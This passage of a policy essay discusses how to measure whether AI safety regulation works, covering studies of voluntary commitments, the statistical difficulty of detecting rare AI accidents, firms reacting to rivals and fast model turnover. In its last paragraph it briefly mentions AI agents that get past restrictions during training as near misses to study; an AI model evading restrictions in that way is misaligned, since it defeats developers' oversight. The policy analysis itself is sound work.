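Regulators can also strengthen voluntary commitments. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by clean-air law. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, but less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties. For AI, this favours checking safety frameworks often over pressing developers to sign new pledges, although inspecting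 an AI model is very different from inspecting a plant.

### Few firms and rare disasters

The workplace studies could detect a 9% improvement because injuries are common. Suppose there are five leading AI developers and each has a 0.2% chance of a serious accident every year. Together they would have one accident a century on average, and a 9.4% reduction would prevent about one every thousand years. No experiment could detect that reduction, even if the accidents were harmful enough to make it very valuable.

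An experiment on five companies would also be unreliable because the companies react to one another. If a regulator inspected two of them, chosen at random, the other three might slow down because their rivals had, or speed up to take their rivals' customers. Comparing the two groups would then give a wrong estimate of the effect of inspections.

AI technology also changes quickly. The federal inspection study followed workplaces for five years, and an AI developer may replace its models many times in that period. A safeguard that worked on one model may fail on the next, so even a well-measured effect could soon be out of date.

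Researchers could study near misses instead of disasters, such as AI agents that get past restrictions during training. Near misses are more common, but a developer that improves its monitoring will find more of them, just as disclosure laws uncovered more breaches. A regulator would learn more by also collecting confidential figures on the staff and computing power devoted to safety, defined the same way for every developer. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so there is time to collect those figures for 2027 and compare them with what developers spend once the audits start.
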